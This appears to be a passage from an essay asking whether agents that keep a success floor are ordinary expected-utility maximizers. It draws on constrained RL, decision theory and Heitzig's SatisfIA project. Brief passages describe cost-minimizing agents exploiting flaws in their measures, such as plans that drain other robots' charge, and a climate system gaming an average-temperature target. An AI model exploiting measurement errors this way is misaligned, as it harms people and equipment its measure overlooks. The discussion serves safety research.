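Freire and Delgado also prove that no fixed penalty secures maximum success in every problem, by constructing a counterexample for any given penalty. For a penalty of 1,000, suppose one plan is certain to succeed but costs 1,001, more than the penalty itself, and another costs 400 but succeeds only half the time. The second plan's expected total, including the penalty, is 400 + 500 = 900, so the agent prefers it to certain success at 1,001.

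Their earlier theorem, that putting success first can require a huge extra cost for a tiny gain, rests on the same kind of example. If certainty costs 1,000 more than a plan that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the slope between them is a million. The slope can be made as steep as we like, so any fixed penalty is too small for some problems. In those problems, the agent that puts success first incurs a very high cost.

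Freire and Delgado ran their experiments on a smaller version of the river problem, with a grid 5 columns wide and 100 rows long. The person starts one row above the waterfall, and every step costs 1. The route over the bridge takes 201 steps and always succeeds. In the strongest current they tried, each stroke has a 20 percent chance of moving the swimmer one column across and an 80 percent chance of moving the swimmer one row closer to the waterfall.

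They tested 72 penalties between 1 and 10,000. At the strongest current, they report the bridge's cost of 201 under two other rules for choosing plans, but not under the penalty.

We can see why with a rough calculation that considers only people who walk upstream and then swim straight across. Entering the river one row higher adds two steps, one on each bank. At a penalty of 10,000, the best place to enter is row 50, where the trip takes about 100 steps and the person drowns about once in 940 crossings. Someone who enters at row 95 saves 10 steps compared with the bridge and drowns about once in 6.5 million crossings. The bridge is better than that plan only if the penalty exceeds 65 million, and allowing cleverer ways of swimming can only raise this figure. Certain success takes about twice as many steps as a success probability of 0.999, but the penalty needed to make it the best choice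 is thousands of times higher.

### Floors that no plan can meet

Return to the parcels sent in advance, and suppose that the loading dock is locked in one run out of 200. No parcel arrives in those runs, however many the agent sends. Its success probability is now 0.995(1 − (1/2)ⁿ), and the price is

λ = 1.44/(0.995 − p).

At a floor of 0.99, the price is 289, twice what it was before. The price goes to infinity as the floor approaches 0.995, and a floor of 0.999, which previously required 10 parcels, can no longer be met.

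The dual function reveals such a floor, because it has no peak. In the four-plan example, a floor of 0.995 is slightly higher than the best plan can manage. At any price above 150, the priced agent chooses the exhaustive plan, so

d(λ) = 0.995λ − (0.99λ − 10) = 10 + 0.005λ.

This lower bound on the cost of meeting the floor is 15 at a price of 1,000 and 5,010 at a price of a million. It grows without limit as the price rises because no amount of money is enough to meet the floor. Paternain and colleagues note the same behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a constraint that no policy can satisfy has an infinite multiplier.

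Many learning algorithms search for the price while they train the agent. After each round, they update it by a rule such as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − P)),

where P is the agent's current success probability and η sets the size of the step. The price goes up while the agent misses the floor and comes down once it has success to spare. If the floor is 0.995 and the agent can reach only 0.99, every round adds at least 0.005η to the price, and the process never settles.

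Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure on purpose. They trained a character to navigate a video-game arena and, for the first 7.5 million steps, also required it never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept growing, the network that estimates the value of the agent's actions diverged, and performance collapsed. Performance didn't recover when they switched to a feasible requirement for the last 2.5 million steps.

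Training remained stable when Roy and colleagues rescaled the weights on the main objective and the constraints to always add up to 1. This limits the size of the updates but doesn't by itself limit the price, because if the weight on a constraint approaches 1, the weight on everything else approaches 0, and the ratio between them can grow without bound.

The multiplier can also keep growing when the floor is reachable but the agent hasn't yet learned to reach it. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained simulated and real robots to use as little effort as possible while keeping the task reward above a lower bound. An untrained robot fails at the task, so the multiplier climbs from the start and may become large enough to destabilize learning. Like Roy and colleagues, they rescaled the two weights, but they also capped the multiplier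 and started training at the cap, so that training would focus on the task before saving effort.

Bohez and colleagues also point out that a floor may be reachable on average but not at every moment. An agent can't get the reward for holding a pendulum upright while the pendulum is still swinging up, so it can't meet the same lower bound in every state, even though the task as a whole is easy.

### What a maximum price does

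Capping the price changes the instruction. With a cap of γ, the agent in effect minimizes

C(π) + γ max(0, p − P(π)),

so it may miss the floor if it pays γ per unit of shortfall. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves a version of this equivalence for machine-learning problems with a constraint on each data point, where clipping the multipliers amounts to relaxing the most demanding constraints.

If the price at the floor is below γ, the cap has no effect and the agent meets its floor. If the price would exceed γ, the agent behaves like a priced agent with λ = γ. With a cap of 500 and no locked dock, the parcel agent meets a floor of 0.99 exactly. If the designer raises the floor to 0.999, the agent reaches only about 0.997.

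Any plan that exceeds the success floor gives an upper bound on the price, so a designer who knows of such a plan can cap the price without excluding the correct value. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves a bound of this kind for constrained Markov decision processes. The bound weakens as the floor approaches the highest achievable success probability, because even the plan most likely to succeed then exceeds the floor only slightly.

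Without such a plan, designers may set the cap by experiment. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the constraint is a safety budget, and the multiplier is the price of exceeding it. The researchers ran their trained agents at eight fixed prices from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the cap at the highest price up to which the agent kept more than 75 percent of the reward it earned with no safety price. The caps ranged from 1 in a simple navigation task to 30 in two harder tasks. When the price adjusted from one episode to the next, its average on the training tasks peaked at between a quarter and half of the cap. The caps therefore left plenty of room, but the researchers based them on how much performance they were willing to lose, not on safety.

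A gentler option is to penalize each further bit of shortfall more than the last. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses a method of this kind, which relaxes a constraint until the marginal saving equals the marginal penalty for relaxing it. If the penalty for a shortfall of u is βu²/2, the agent lets the shortfall grow until λ = βu. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives this rule as u = λ/β.

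If the dock is locked in one run out of 200, the floor is 0.999 and β is a million, the agent would send about 11.5 parcels and succeed 99.47 percent of the time. The designer still has to choose β. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies the same idea to training language models, shows that the original strict constraint returns as β goes to infinity.

### Getting as close as possible

When a floor is out of reach, the obvious fallback is to get as close to it as possible. Pan and colleagues' warehouse vehicle does roughly this when it switches to raising its probability of success. Some optimization methods do it without an added rule. In *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025) study a widely used method that combines a multiplier with an extra penalty for violating a constraint.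 They prove that, under mild assumptions, when a convex problem has no solution, the method converges to solutions of the closest problem that has one. These solutions make the violation as small as possible and, among the points that do so, give the best value of the original objective.

For a success floor, this fallback discards the limit the designer wanted. If every plan has P(π) < p, the shortfall is p − P(π). Since p is constant, the plan with the smallest shortfall is the one with the largest P(π). Cost only breaks ties, and the floor has no effect, so agents with floors of 0.995 and 0.999999 make the same choice. Both put success first, the same rule that makes Freire and Delgado's traveller walk to the bridge.

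The parcel agent shows how abrupt the change can be. With a floor of 0.999 and a dock that is always open, it sends 10 parcels. If the dock is locked in one run out of 200, the agent can't reach the floor. Each additional parcel brings its chance of success closer to 0.995, so an agent told to get as close to the floor as possible never has a reason to stop adding parcels. A priced agent with λ = 1,443 sends 10 parcels in both cases, because an eleventh would raise the chance of success too little to justify sending it.

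An agent that only just meets its floor can also easily fall below it. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) measure how many disturbances, such as gusts of wind pushing a drone off course, are needed to bring a strategy's success probability below its threshold. Among the strategies that meet the threshold, they look for the one that can withstand the most disturbances. A floor-keeping agent instead picks the cheapest, so when its floor is binding it has no success probability to spare, and a small fault may trigger the fallback.

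Designers can prevent this by deciding in advance which requirement to relax if they conflict. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, trained a simulated car to imitate a driver. The car had to brake hard enough to avoid any pedestrian who stepped out, but its acceleration limit sometimes ruled out braking that hard. The driver it was copying hit the pedestrian in 18 percent of cases. The car hit the pedestrian in 31 percent of cases when it obeyed only the acceleration limit, and in 14 percent when the two requirements had equal weight. When avoiding the pedestrian took priority, the car had no collisions and exceeded the acceleration limit as little as possible.

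That was a toy experiment, but the same kind of ranking would work for a success floor. The designer could rank a spending limit above the floor. With a limit of 12 parcels, the agent would still send 10 when the dock is always open. If the dock is sometimes locked and the floor can't be reached, the agent would send 12 and stop, with a success probability of about 99.5 percent.

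## The case that floor-keeping agents are ordinary maximizers

People who regard a floor-keeping agent as an ordinary maximizer can start from duality, since some price reproduces the agent's choice in almost any single problem. They can also argue, without relying on duality, from the losses that an agent without a utility function would suffer and from how hard the floor-keeping agent works to lower its cost. Some planning researchers go further and propose using a utility function in place of a floor.

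### One problem seen from outside

Suppose an observer knows the success probability and expected cost of all four plans in the earlier example and sees the robot choose the careful one. The robot may have a floor of 0.95, or it may value success at 100. Watching it repeat the errand doesn't help, because either kind of agent would choose the careful plan every time. By the duality proof, the observer can't tell the two kinds apart whenever a finite price matches the floor, so in each such problem the observer can describe the robot as an expected-utility maximizer.

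On this view, a floor is just a convenient way to specify a utility function when people can't or won't write one down, as with Goldman and Boddy's engineers.

With a floor of 0.97, the robot divides its runs evenly between the careful and exhaustive plans. A priced agent with λ at 150 is indifferent between the two, so it might also divide its runs evenly, but it has no reason to prefer that division to any other. The observer can't rule out that the robot is a priced agent, but would then have to treat the even split as a coincidence.

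### The argument from coherence

Suppose a robot prefers the careful plan to the exhaustive one, the exhaustive plan to the basic one, and the basic plan to the careful one. If it will pay a small fee for each swap to a plan it prefers, then after three swaps it has the plan it started with and has paid three fees. A trader could repeat this until the robot had no money left. Coherence arguments start from losses like these and conclude that any agent that avoids them must act as if it had a utility function.

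A commenter on Jobst Heitzig's research agenda, which calls for AI agents that don't optimize, argued that if an agent won't make a circle of trades that leaves it with only a loss, some utility function describes its goal, so the useful question is which function it maximizes. The commenter credited this argument to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. According to another comment, an agent that anyone can exploit without limit isn't competent enough to be a threat, and a superintelligent agent wouldn't let itself be exploited this way.

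Heitzig replied that one can always find a function that an agent's behaviour maximizes, but that this is trivial. For any deterministic program, one can define a function that assigns 1 to the output the program gives for each input and 0 to every other output. The program "maximizes" this function only because someone constructed the function to fit. Heitzig argued that a program that behaves like a maximizer isn't necessarily one, and that the danger comes from agents, or training procedures, that choose behaviour by searching for the maximum of some function. Heitzig also doubted that people with incoherent preferences must lose money, because they do so only if they always act on those preferences like automatons.

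The charge of triviality doesn't refute the duality argument. Heitzig's constructed function would fit any behaviour, but no positive price on success fits an agent that chooses a less reliable plan when a more reliable one has the same cost. When a price does fit, we learn something about how the agent trades success against cost.

Heitzig's distinction between behaviour and process is a better objection, but it does little to distinguish floor-keeping agents from maximizers. The learning algorithms that adjust the price during training still push the agent, at each price, to increase λP(π) − C(π), so the process includes a search for a maximum even though the price changes.

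Avoiding circular trades also proves less than the commenter suggested. A floor-keeping agent avoids them because it ranks the plans that meet the floor by cost and puts all the others below. But to be an expected-utility maximizer, it would also have to score individual outcomes and rank plans by their average score.

Coherence arguments need a stronger condition, called independence, to get from a ranking to an average. An agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin deciding the gamble has already been tossed but the result is hidden. If it landed heads, the agent gets C whatever it chose, so its choice matters only if the coin landed tails, and then it should choose A.

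Someone persuaded by the coherence argument will expect a capable agent to satisfy independence and therefore to maximize expected utility. But a floor-keeping agent can violate independence. The argument gives such an agent a reason to give up the floor, but it doesn't show that the agent was already a maximizer.

### Minimizing cost at full strength

Heitzig thought Miles had a different kind of agent in mind. As Heitzig understood the videos, Miles assumes that an agent told to satisfy a constraint will maximize the probability of satisfying it. Heitzig's agents accept any policy whose expected total falls within a range. The user sets that range and asks for a success probability well below 100 percent. A floor-keeping agent doesn't maximize success either, but unlike Heitzig's agents, it has to find the plan with the lowest cost among those that meet the floor.

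That search raises a worry Yudkowsky describes in Arbital about AI systems that minimize their side effects as hard as they can. If the measure of impact had even a subtle flaw, such a system would tend to exploit it, while a system that optimized mildly might not. Yudkowsky would like a measure that could withstand unlimited optimization, but argues that designers should assume any part may be flawed and try to make the rest of the system safe anyway.

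A rough calculation shows how minimizing cost favors plans whose costs are underestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans meet the floor and all of them really cost 4, but the robot's estimates of their costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest estimate will then be about 2.4. With a million plans, it will be about 1.6, because a larger set of plans is likely to include larger underestimates.

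The only harm from random errors like these is that the robot ends up with less charge than it expected. Systematic errors are worse. If the robot's meter doesn't count charge taken from other robots, plans that drain them will appear to use little charge, and the robot will seek those plans out.

Still, an agent that minimizes an accurate measure of its energy use has no reason to seize more energy than its success floor requires, and that measure can't fall below zero. The danger from this agent depends on what the measure leaves out, whereas Yudkowsky's pink-car maximizer is dangerous even when it measures everything in its utility function correctly.

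Minimizing cost would also break the first of Heitzig's "Six Laws of Non-Optimizing", which forbids trying to optimize an agent's behaviour by any metric.

### A utility function that gives the goal priority

Planning researchers have also come to expected utility, in their case because they were dissatisfied with rules that put success first, such as the one in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (2017). *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and must reach the airport by 11 p.m. The probability of arriving on time is 0.999 if the traveller leaves at once and 0.998 if they leave two hours later, so a traveller who puts success first always leaves at once.

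The alternative is Freire and Delgado's utility function, a constant K for reaching the goal plus a utility of cost, u(C). Let u stay between limits of 0 and 1 and fall as the cost rises. Freire and Delgado compare a plan that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The more reliable plan is worth at least 0.90K, even if its cost is so high that u is zero. The cheaper plan is worth at most 0.89(K + 1), which assumes that its successes have the best possible utility of cost and its failures the worst. The more reliable plan is therefore certain to win if

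0.90K > 0.89K + 0.89, or K > 89.

The costs don't appear in this inequality. If both plans incur their costs whether or not they succeed, a priced agent prefers the more reliable plan only when λ exceeds 999/0.01 = 99,900. If that plan cost a billion, λ would have to exceed about 100 billion, but any K above 89 would still be enough.

A designer who thinks one percentage point isn't worth 999 can choose a smaller K. Suppose u(C) is e^(−0.1C), the exponential form Freire and Delgado used in their experiments, and a failed run scores zero. The agent switches to the lower-cost plan when K falls below about 80.5. The 89 figure is higher because it covers every utility of cost with the same limits.

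The same reasoning works for any pair of plans. If K is at least α/(1 − α), the agent's chosen plan succeeds at least α times as often as any alternative.

| Guaranteed share of the best possible success probability | K required |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

*GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) generalizes this guarantee to a property called α-strong priority. Rules that put success first satisfy it with α = 1. Rules with a fixed penalty for failure satisfy it only with α = 0, because in some problems success costs more than the penalty and the agent gives up. With the utility function, a designer can choose α without knowing anything about the problem.

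This is a strong point in favour of expected utility. An agent with K set at 19 uses the same utility function in every task, so it is a maximizer in the most demanding sense. It also never accepts less than 95 percent of the highest success probability available to it. Many designers who ask for a floor may want something like this.

The guarantee is relative, so it differs from a floor. If the best plan succeeds half the time, the agent may choose one that succeeds only 47.5 percent of the time. The agent may also far exceed the guarantee. In the river problem, Freire and Delgado set K at 1, which guarantees a success probability of only one half, but the person crossed safely more than 96 percent of the time in every current they tried.

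*α-MCMP* (2023), from the same research group, returns to a success floor. It has the agent find the lowest-cost plan that succeeds exactly α times as often as the plan most likely to succeed. Because the agent can give up at no cost, this is equivalent to requiring at least that success rate. The rule gives the same α-strong guarantee as the utility function, but the two can lead to different choices.

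In one example, the success floor α is 0.95, and the agent can take a plan that always succeeds at a cost of 101 or one that succeeds 95 percent of the time at a cost of 100. With K at 20, the expected-utility maximizer takes the certain plan, which scores about 20 against 19 for the other. The floor-keeping agent takes the certain plan with probability 0.95 and otherwise gives up at once. This meets the floor at an expected cost of 95.95, which is less than the cost of either plan alone.

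In experiments on three planning problems, the floor-keeping agent always succeeded at exactly the level its floor required, while the expected-utility maximizer always did better than its guarantee. In one version of the river problem, with one setting of u, the maximizer was certain to cross even when α was only 0.001. The floor therefore gives more control to a designer who wants a particular level of reliability.

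Limiting the utility of cost has side effects too. An agent that uses e^(−0.1C) cares a lot about its first few units of cost and very little about later ones. Suppose K is 1, a failed run again scores zero, and the agent can either spend another 20 and succeed for certain or spend another 2 and succeed 90 percent of the time. If it has spent nothing so far, it chooses the 90 percent option, which scores 1.64, over the certain one, which scores 1.14. If it has already spent 50, it chooses the certain option, which scores 1.001, over the 90 percent one, which scores 0.905.

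The best action therefore depends on how much the agent has already spent, which can make a plan too large to store. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) shows that the exponential form keeps the best plan finite, although the plan still takes a lot of memory.

The agent also stops minimizing expected cost. In the river problem with the strongest current, Freire and Delgado found that, at the same expected cost, their utility function gave a lower success probability than a penalty did. Making u fall more slowly as cost rose narrowed this gap. Such plans lie above the cost frontier, so no floor-keeping agent would choose them.

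### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, has its own version of the claim that every goal is something to maximize. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what an agent's preferences must be like for this to be true. They consider preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observed and did, and prove that a reward function can represent them exactly when they meet five conditions:

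- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which it prefers.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** the value of what follows a step, relative to the value of the same future without that step, depends only on a discount factor for the step.

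John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four conditions to justify expected utility. The fifth lets the agent add up rewards one step at a time. Without discounting, it means that an agent facing two equally likely histories doesn't mind which one has a given step added at the start.

A priced agent meets all five. Its reward is minus the cost of each step, plus λ when it reaches the goal. Freire and Delgado's agent meets the first four but fails the fifth, because the cost so far affects how it compares futures. They fix this by including that cost in each state's description, and the reward for a step is then the change in u.

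A floor-keeping agent satisfies completeness and transitivity if it treats all plans that miss the floor as equally bad. It also satisfies temporal indifference without discounting, as long as the extra step adds cost without affecting success. The average cost and the success probability are then the same whichever of the two histories gets that step.

Bowling and colleagues show that agents with constraints of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. The four plans illustrate the failure of continuity. With a floor of 0.95, the agent prefers the careful plan to the exhaustive one and the exhaustive plan to the basic one. But no mix of careful and basic is exactly as good as exhaustive. Including any of the basic plan brings success below 0.95, which makes the mix worse than the exhaustive plan. Leaving it out gives the careful plan, which is better than the exhaustive one.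 (The corresponding example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains a slip, because the option it describes as breaking the constraint actually satisfies it. Replacing that option with one that does break the constraint repairs the example.)

A cap on the price would restore continuity. Suppose the agent may miss its floor at a penalty of 500 per unit of shortfall. The basic plan then has a total cost of 76, which is its own cost of 1 plus a penalty of 75. A mix of about 92 percent careful and 8 percent basic has a total cost of 10, the same as the exhaustive plan. Independence can still fail, because the agent is penalized for falling short of the floor but gains nothing by exceeding it.

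Someone who thinks the floor-keeping agent is a maximizer can reply that the five conditions apply to its ranking of every possible lottery, while an observer of a single problem sees only its top choice. At a price of 100, a priced agent also puts the careful plan first. The priced agent would consider a mix of five parts careful to one part basic as good as the exhaustive plan, and the floor-keeping agent never would. But neither agent has to reveal this difference while the careful plan is available.

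### Which kind of maximizer each argument supports

Duality shows that the agent is a maximizer in the middle sense, meaning that its plan maximizes the expected value of some utility function within one decision problem. It doesn't show that one utility function covers every task, as the most demanding sense requires, because the observer works out the price separately for each problem.

The argument from circular trades supports calling the agent a maximizer only in the weakest sense, that it picks the top option of some ranking. If its preferences also satisfied independence and continuity, it would maximize expected utility over all lotteries, and if those preferences never changed, it would maximize the same utility function in every task. But a floor-keeping agent can violate both independence and continuity, so the stronger argument doesn't apply to it.

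The point about minimizing cost also shows that the agent is a maximizer in the weakest sense. This matters more for safety than "weakest" suggests, because the agent searches for the lowest cost and will exploit errors in how it measures cost. The point doesn't show that the agent has a utility function over outcomes.

Freire and Delgado's agent is a maximizer in the strictest sense, but it differs from the agent with a floor. They show that a single utility function can guarantee a share of the best possible success probability in every problem, which weakens the case for a floor.

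A floor-keeping agent's preferences violate at least one of the five conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, so no reward function reproduces its whole ranking of lotteries. The agent is therefore not a maximizer in the most demanding sense, although a reward function can still reproduce its choice in a single problem.

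## The case that they are a different kind of agent

A priced agent uses the same price for success in every problem. A floor-keeping agent requires a minimum probability of success, so the price that would explain its choice varies with how much reliability costs in each problem. People who see two kinds of agent start from this difference. They can also construct pairs of choices that no single utility function explains.

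### Where the price comes from

Suppose the warehouse robot inspects its route before it sets out, and inspection is its only cost. If it spends C on inspection, it fails with probability 0.2/C in a tidy warehouse and 1/C in a cluttered one.

Write the failure probability as k/C, so that k is 0.2 in the tidy warehouse and 1 in the cluttered one. A floor of p then requires C = k/(1 − p), and the slope of this curve is the price:

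λ = k/(1 − p)².

This holds for floors above one half. Below that, mixing a more careful plan with doing nothing costs less. At a floor of 0.95, the price is 400k. A priced agent with λ = 80 instead raises its success probability until the slope reaches 80.

| Warehouse | Cost of meeting a 0.95 floor | Price at that floor | Success probability at λ = 80 | Cost at λ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 4 | 80 | 0.95 | 4 |
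| Cluttered | 20 | 400 | 0.89 | 8.9 |

The two agents behave identically in the tidy warehouse. An observer who inferred a price of 80 from that behavior would expect the robot to spend 8.9 in the cluttered warehouse and fail about one time in nine. The robot with the success floor instead spends 20 and fails one time in twenty.

One could still call the robot a maximizer whose price is 80 in one warehouse and 400 in the other, but this wouldn't help predict what it will do in a third. To work out its price there, one would need to know the floor and the warehouse's costs, which already determine what it will do.

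Freire and Delgado proved an extreme case of the same dependence, that no fixed penalty secures maximum success in every problem. Designers who want a given reliability from a utility maximizer also have to start from that reliability and work out the reward from it. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* gives a formula for calculating a goal reward large enough to guarantee the user's chosen success threshold.

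### A preference that reverses

The warehouse example shows that no single price fits the agent's choices. A stronger argument rules out every utility function over success and cost, even those in which utility isn't proportional to cost.

Suppose the success floor is 0.90 and there are two plans. The reliable plan succeeds with probability 0.95 at a cost of 5, and the cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.85 at a cost of 1. The floor-keeping robot chooses the reliable plan because the cheap one falls below the floor.

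Now suppose that, half the time, a passing worker carries the parcel to the dock before the robot sets out. In those runs the robot succeeds at no cost, and in the rest it follows its plan. It has to choose the plan without knowing whether the worker will come.

| Choice | Success probability | Expected cost | Score at price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable plan | 0.95 | 5 | 0.95λ − 5 |
| Cheap plan | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85λ − 1 |
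| Reliable plan, with the worker | 0.975 | 2.5 | 0.975λ − 2.5 |
| Cheap plan, with the worker | 0.925 | 0.5 | 0.925λ − 0.5 |

With the worker's help, both plans clear the floor, so the robot switches to the cheap one.

No expected-utility maximizer has both of these preferences. Let R and S be the expected utilities of the reliable and cheap plans on their own, and let u be the utility of a free success. With the worker, the expected utilities become ½R + ½u and ½S + ½u. They differ by ½(R − S), which has the same sign as R − S, so whichever plan is better without the worker is also better with it, whatever the utility function.

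The robot breaks the independence condition here because its floor applies to the whole lottery. The worker alone supplies a success probability of 0.50, so the robot's own plan needs a success probability of only 0.80 to bring the total to 0.90. The robot switches as soon as the worker's chance of coming reaches one third. If that chance reached 0.90, the robot could meet its floor without moving.

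A priced agent never reverses its preference. Without the worker, it prefers the reliable plan when 0.1λ is more than 4, and with the worker, when 0.05λ is more than 2. The threshold is λ = 40 in both cases because the worker halves both the extra cost of the reliable plan and the extra success it brings.

If λ is exactly 40, a priced agent is indifferent in both cases and could happen to choose as the robot does. A small change to the example rules this out. If the cheap plan costs nothing when the worker is absent, the robot still takes the reliable plan, but a priced agent would do so only if λ were at least 50. Matching the robot's choice when the worker is present, where the costs are unchanged, still requires λ to be at most 40.

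Here, two top choices, one from each problem, are enough to rule out a common utility function, so the argument holds even though an observer never sees an agent's whole ranking.

Bowling and colleagues use an even mix in the same way, for an agent that maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another at zero or above. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies their result to animals that, for example, gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget. It adds that such a goal may require acting randomly, such as foraging half the time, whereas an agent that maximizes a single expected reward always has a best plan without randomness.

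The two delivery plans show this too. If the robot may toss a coin to choose between them, it will give each plan an even chance, which yields a success probability of exactly 0.90 at a cost of 3. It strictly prefers this mix to either plan alone. An expected-utility maximizer can't have that preference, because the mix's score is the average of the two plans' scores, and an average is never higher than both.

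### Rankings that no reward reproduces

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result about agents that learn from rewards. These rewards depend only on the current state and action, and later rewards count for less. One objective they study, ConSat, ranks policies that meet a threshold by a second quantity and ranks the rest by how close they come to the threshold. If the threshold applies to success and the second quantity is negative cost, ConSat describes an agent that minimizes cost when it can meet the success floor and otherwise gets as close to the floor as it can.

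They prove that if any single reward reproduces the ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces ConSat's ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

The four-plan example shows how easy the failure is to miss. With a floor of 0.95, ConSat ranks the four plans in the same order as a priced agent with λ at 100. The rankings differ once mixes of plans are included. A mix of nine parts careful to one part basic scores 89.8 and the exhaustive plan scores 89, so the priced agent prefers the mix. But the mix's success probability is 0.935, which is below the floor, so ConSat prefers the exhaustive plan.

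Skalse and Abate compare whole rankings of policies, not just the best policy, for two reasons. First, if a reward only had to make the desired policy optimal, the question would be close to trivial, since some reward does that for any deterministic policy that doesn't change over time. Second, training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank correctly the imperfect policies that training might produce. A designer who trained the robot at a price of 100 and stopped early could end up with a robot that follows the nine-to-one mix and misses its floor.

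### Mathematical and economic equivalence

Operations researchers argued over a version of this question decades ago. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper had developed chance-constrained programming, which resembles a floor because a decision must satisfy a requirement with at least a given probability. A rival method, stochastic programming with recourse, resembles a price because it lets the decision fall short and penalizes the consequences. Symonds (1968), in *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems*, showed that several problems of minimizing expected loss can be restated as equivalent problems with probability constraints.

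Garstka, another operations researcher, distinguished mathematical from economic equivalence. Roughly, two models are mathematically equivalent if suitable settings make them recommend the same decision. Economic equivalence is stricter and requires that the decision-maker be able to use either model in place of the other.

In the tidy warehouse, a floor of 0.95 and a price of 80 are mathematically equivalent, but they lead to different behavior in the cluttered warehouse, where inspection is five times as expensive. With the floor, the robot spends 20 and stays 95 percent reliable, while with the price it spends 8.9 and drops to 89 percent. The equivalence also doesn't save the manager any work, because finding the price of 80 requires first working out what reliability costs.

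In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) built on Garstka's distinction to criticize chance constraints. They argued that much of the practical usefulness is lost in moving between the two kinds of model, found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and judged the technique seriously deficient for modelling decisions.

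Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* that their critics had based a general indictment on a very simple artificial example and had analysed even that example wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) called this response tangential in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* and said it left their conclusions unaffected.

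A later exchange concerned utility functions. Jagannathan had introduced one for a chance-constrained problem, partly to answer Blau's examples of odd behaviour when such an agent can buy information. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that the resulting maximization problem was not equivalent to the original. According to Jagannathan's *Response*, LaValle held that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments, which would invalidate the results about chance constraints. Jagannathan offered a counterexample to that requirement.

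These disputes support the view that a floor and a price are different instructions, but they don't show that the floor is better. Hogan and colleagues accepted the difference and took it as a reason to avoid floors.

### Why anyone would want such an agent

The fullest case for building agents that aren't ordinary maximizers comes from SatisfIA, Heitzig's project on agents with aspirations. Its project page appeals to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the page's example, the designers of an AI system that manages the climate would tell it to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than give it a complicated function of temperature and GDP to maximize.

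The project hopes to gain freedom in choosing a policy. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, will maximize a given function, while many policies can keep a quantity within a range. A SatisfIA summary proposes using this freedom to choose a safe policy.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) work this out for several quantities at once. The user specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten apples and oranges altogether for at most one euro each. A success floor fits this format because the user can also set a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one.

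For the four plans, a user might accept any success probability of at least 0.95 and any expected cost up to 10. The careful plan, the exhaustive plan, and a mix of four parts exhaustive to one part basic all qualify. The mix succeeds 95.2 percent of the time at an expected cost of 8.2. An aspiration-based agent could choose whichever of these disturbs people in the aisles least. The floor-keeping agent has to take the careful plan, because minimizing cost leaves it no other choice among the options that meet the floor.

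Meeting a target on average is not safe in itself. The SatisfIA summary gives the example of a system that must return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level in expectation. It could do so by choosing at random, with the right odds, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithms therefore use intermediate actions at each step. They pick one action that would fall short of the target and another that would exceed it, mix them to hit the target exactly, and then adjust the target for the next step.

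Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria for choosing those actions. One is how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings, either by malfunctioning or on purpose. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people do similar tasks. They advise against simply minimizing any of these measures. Their agent chooses its actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely.

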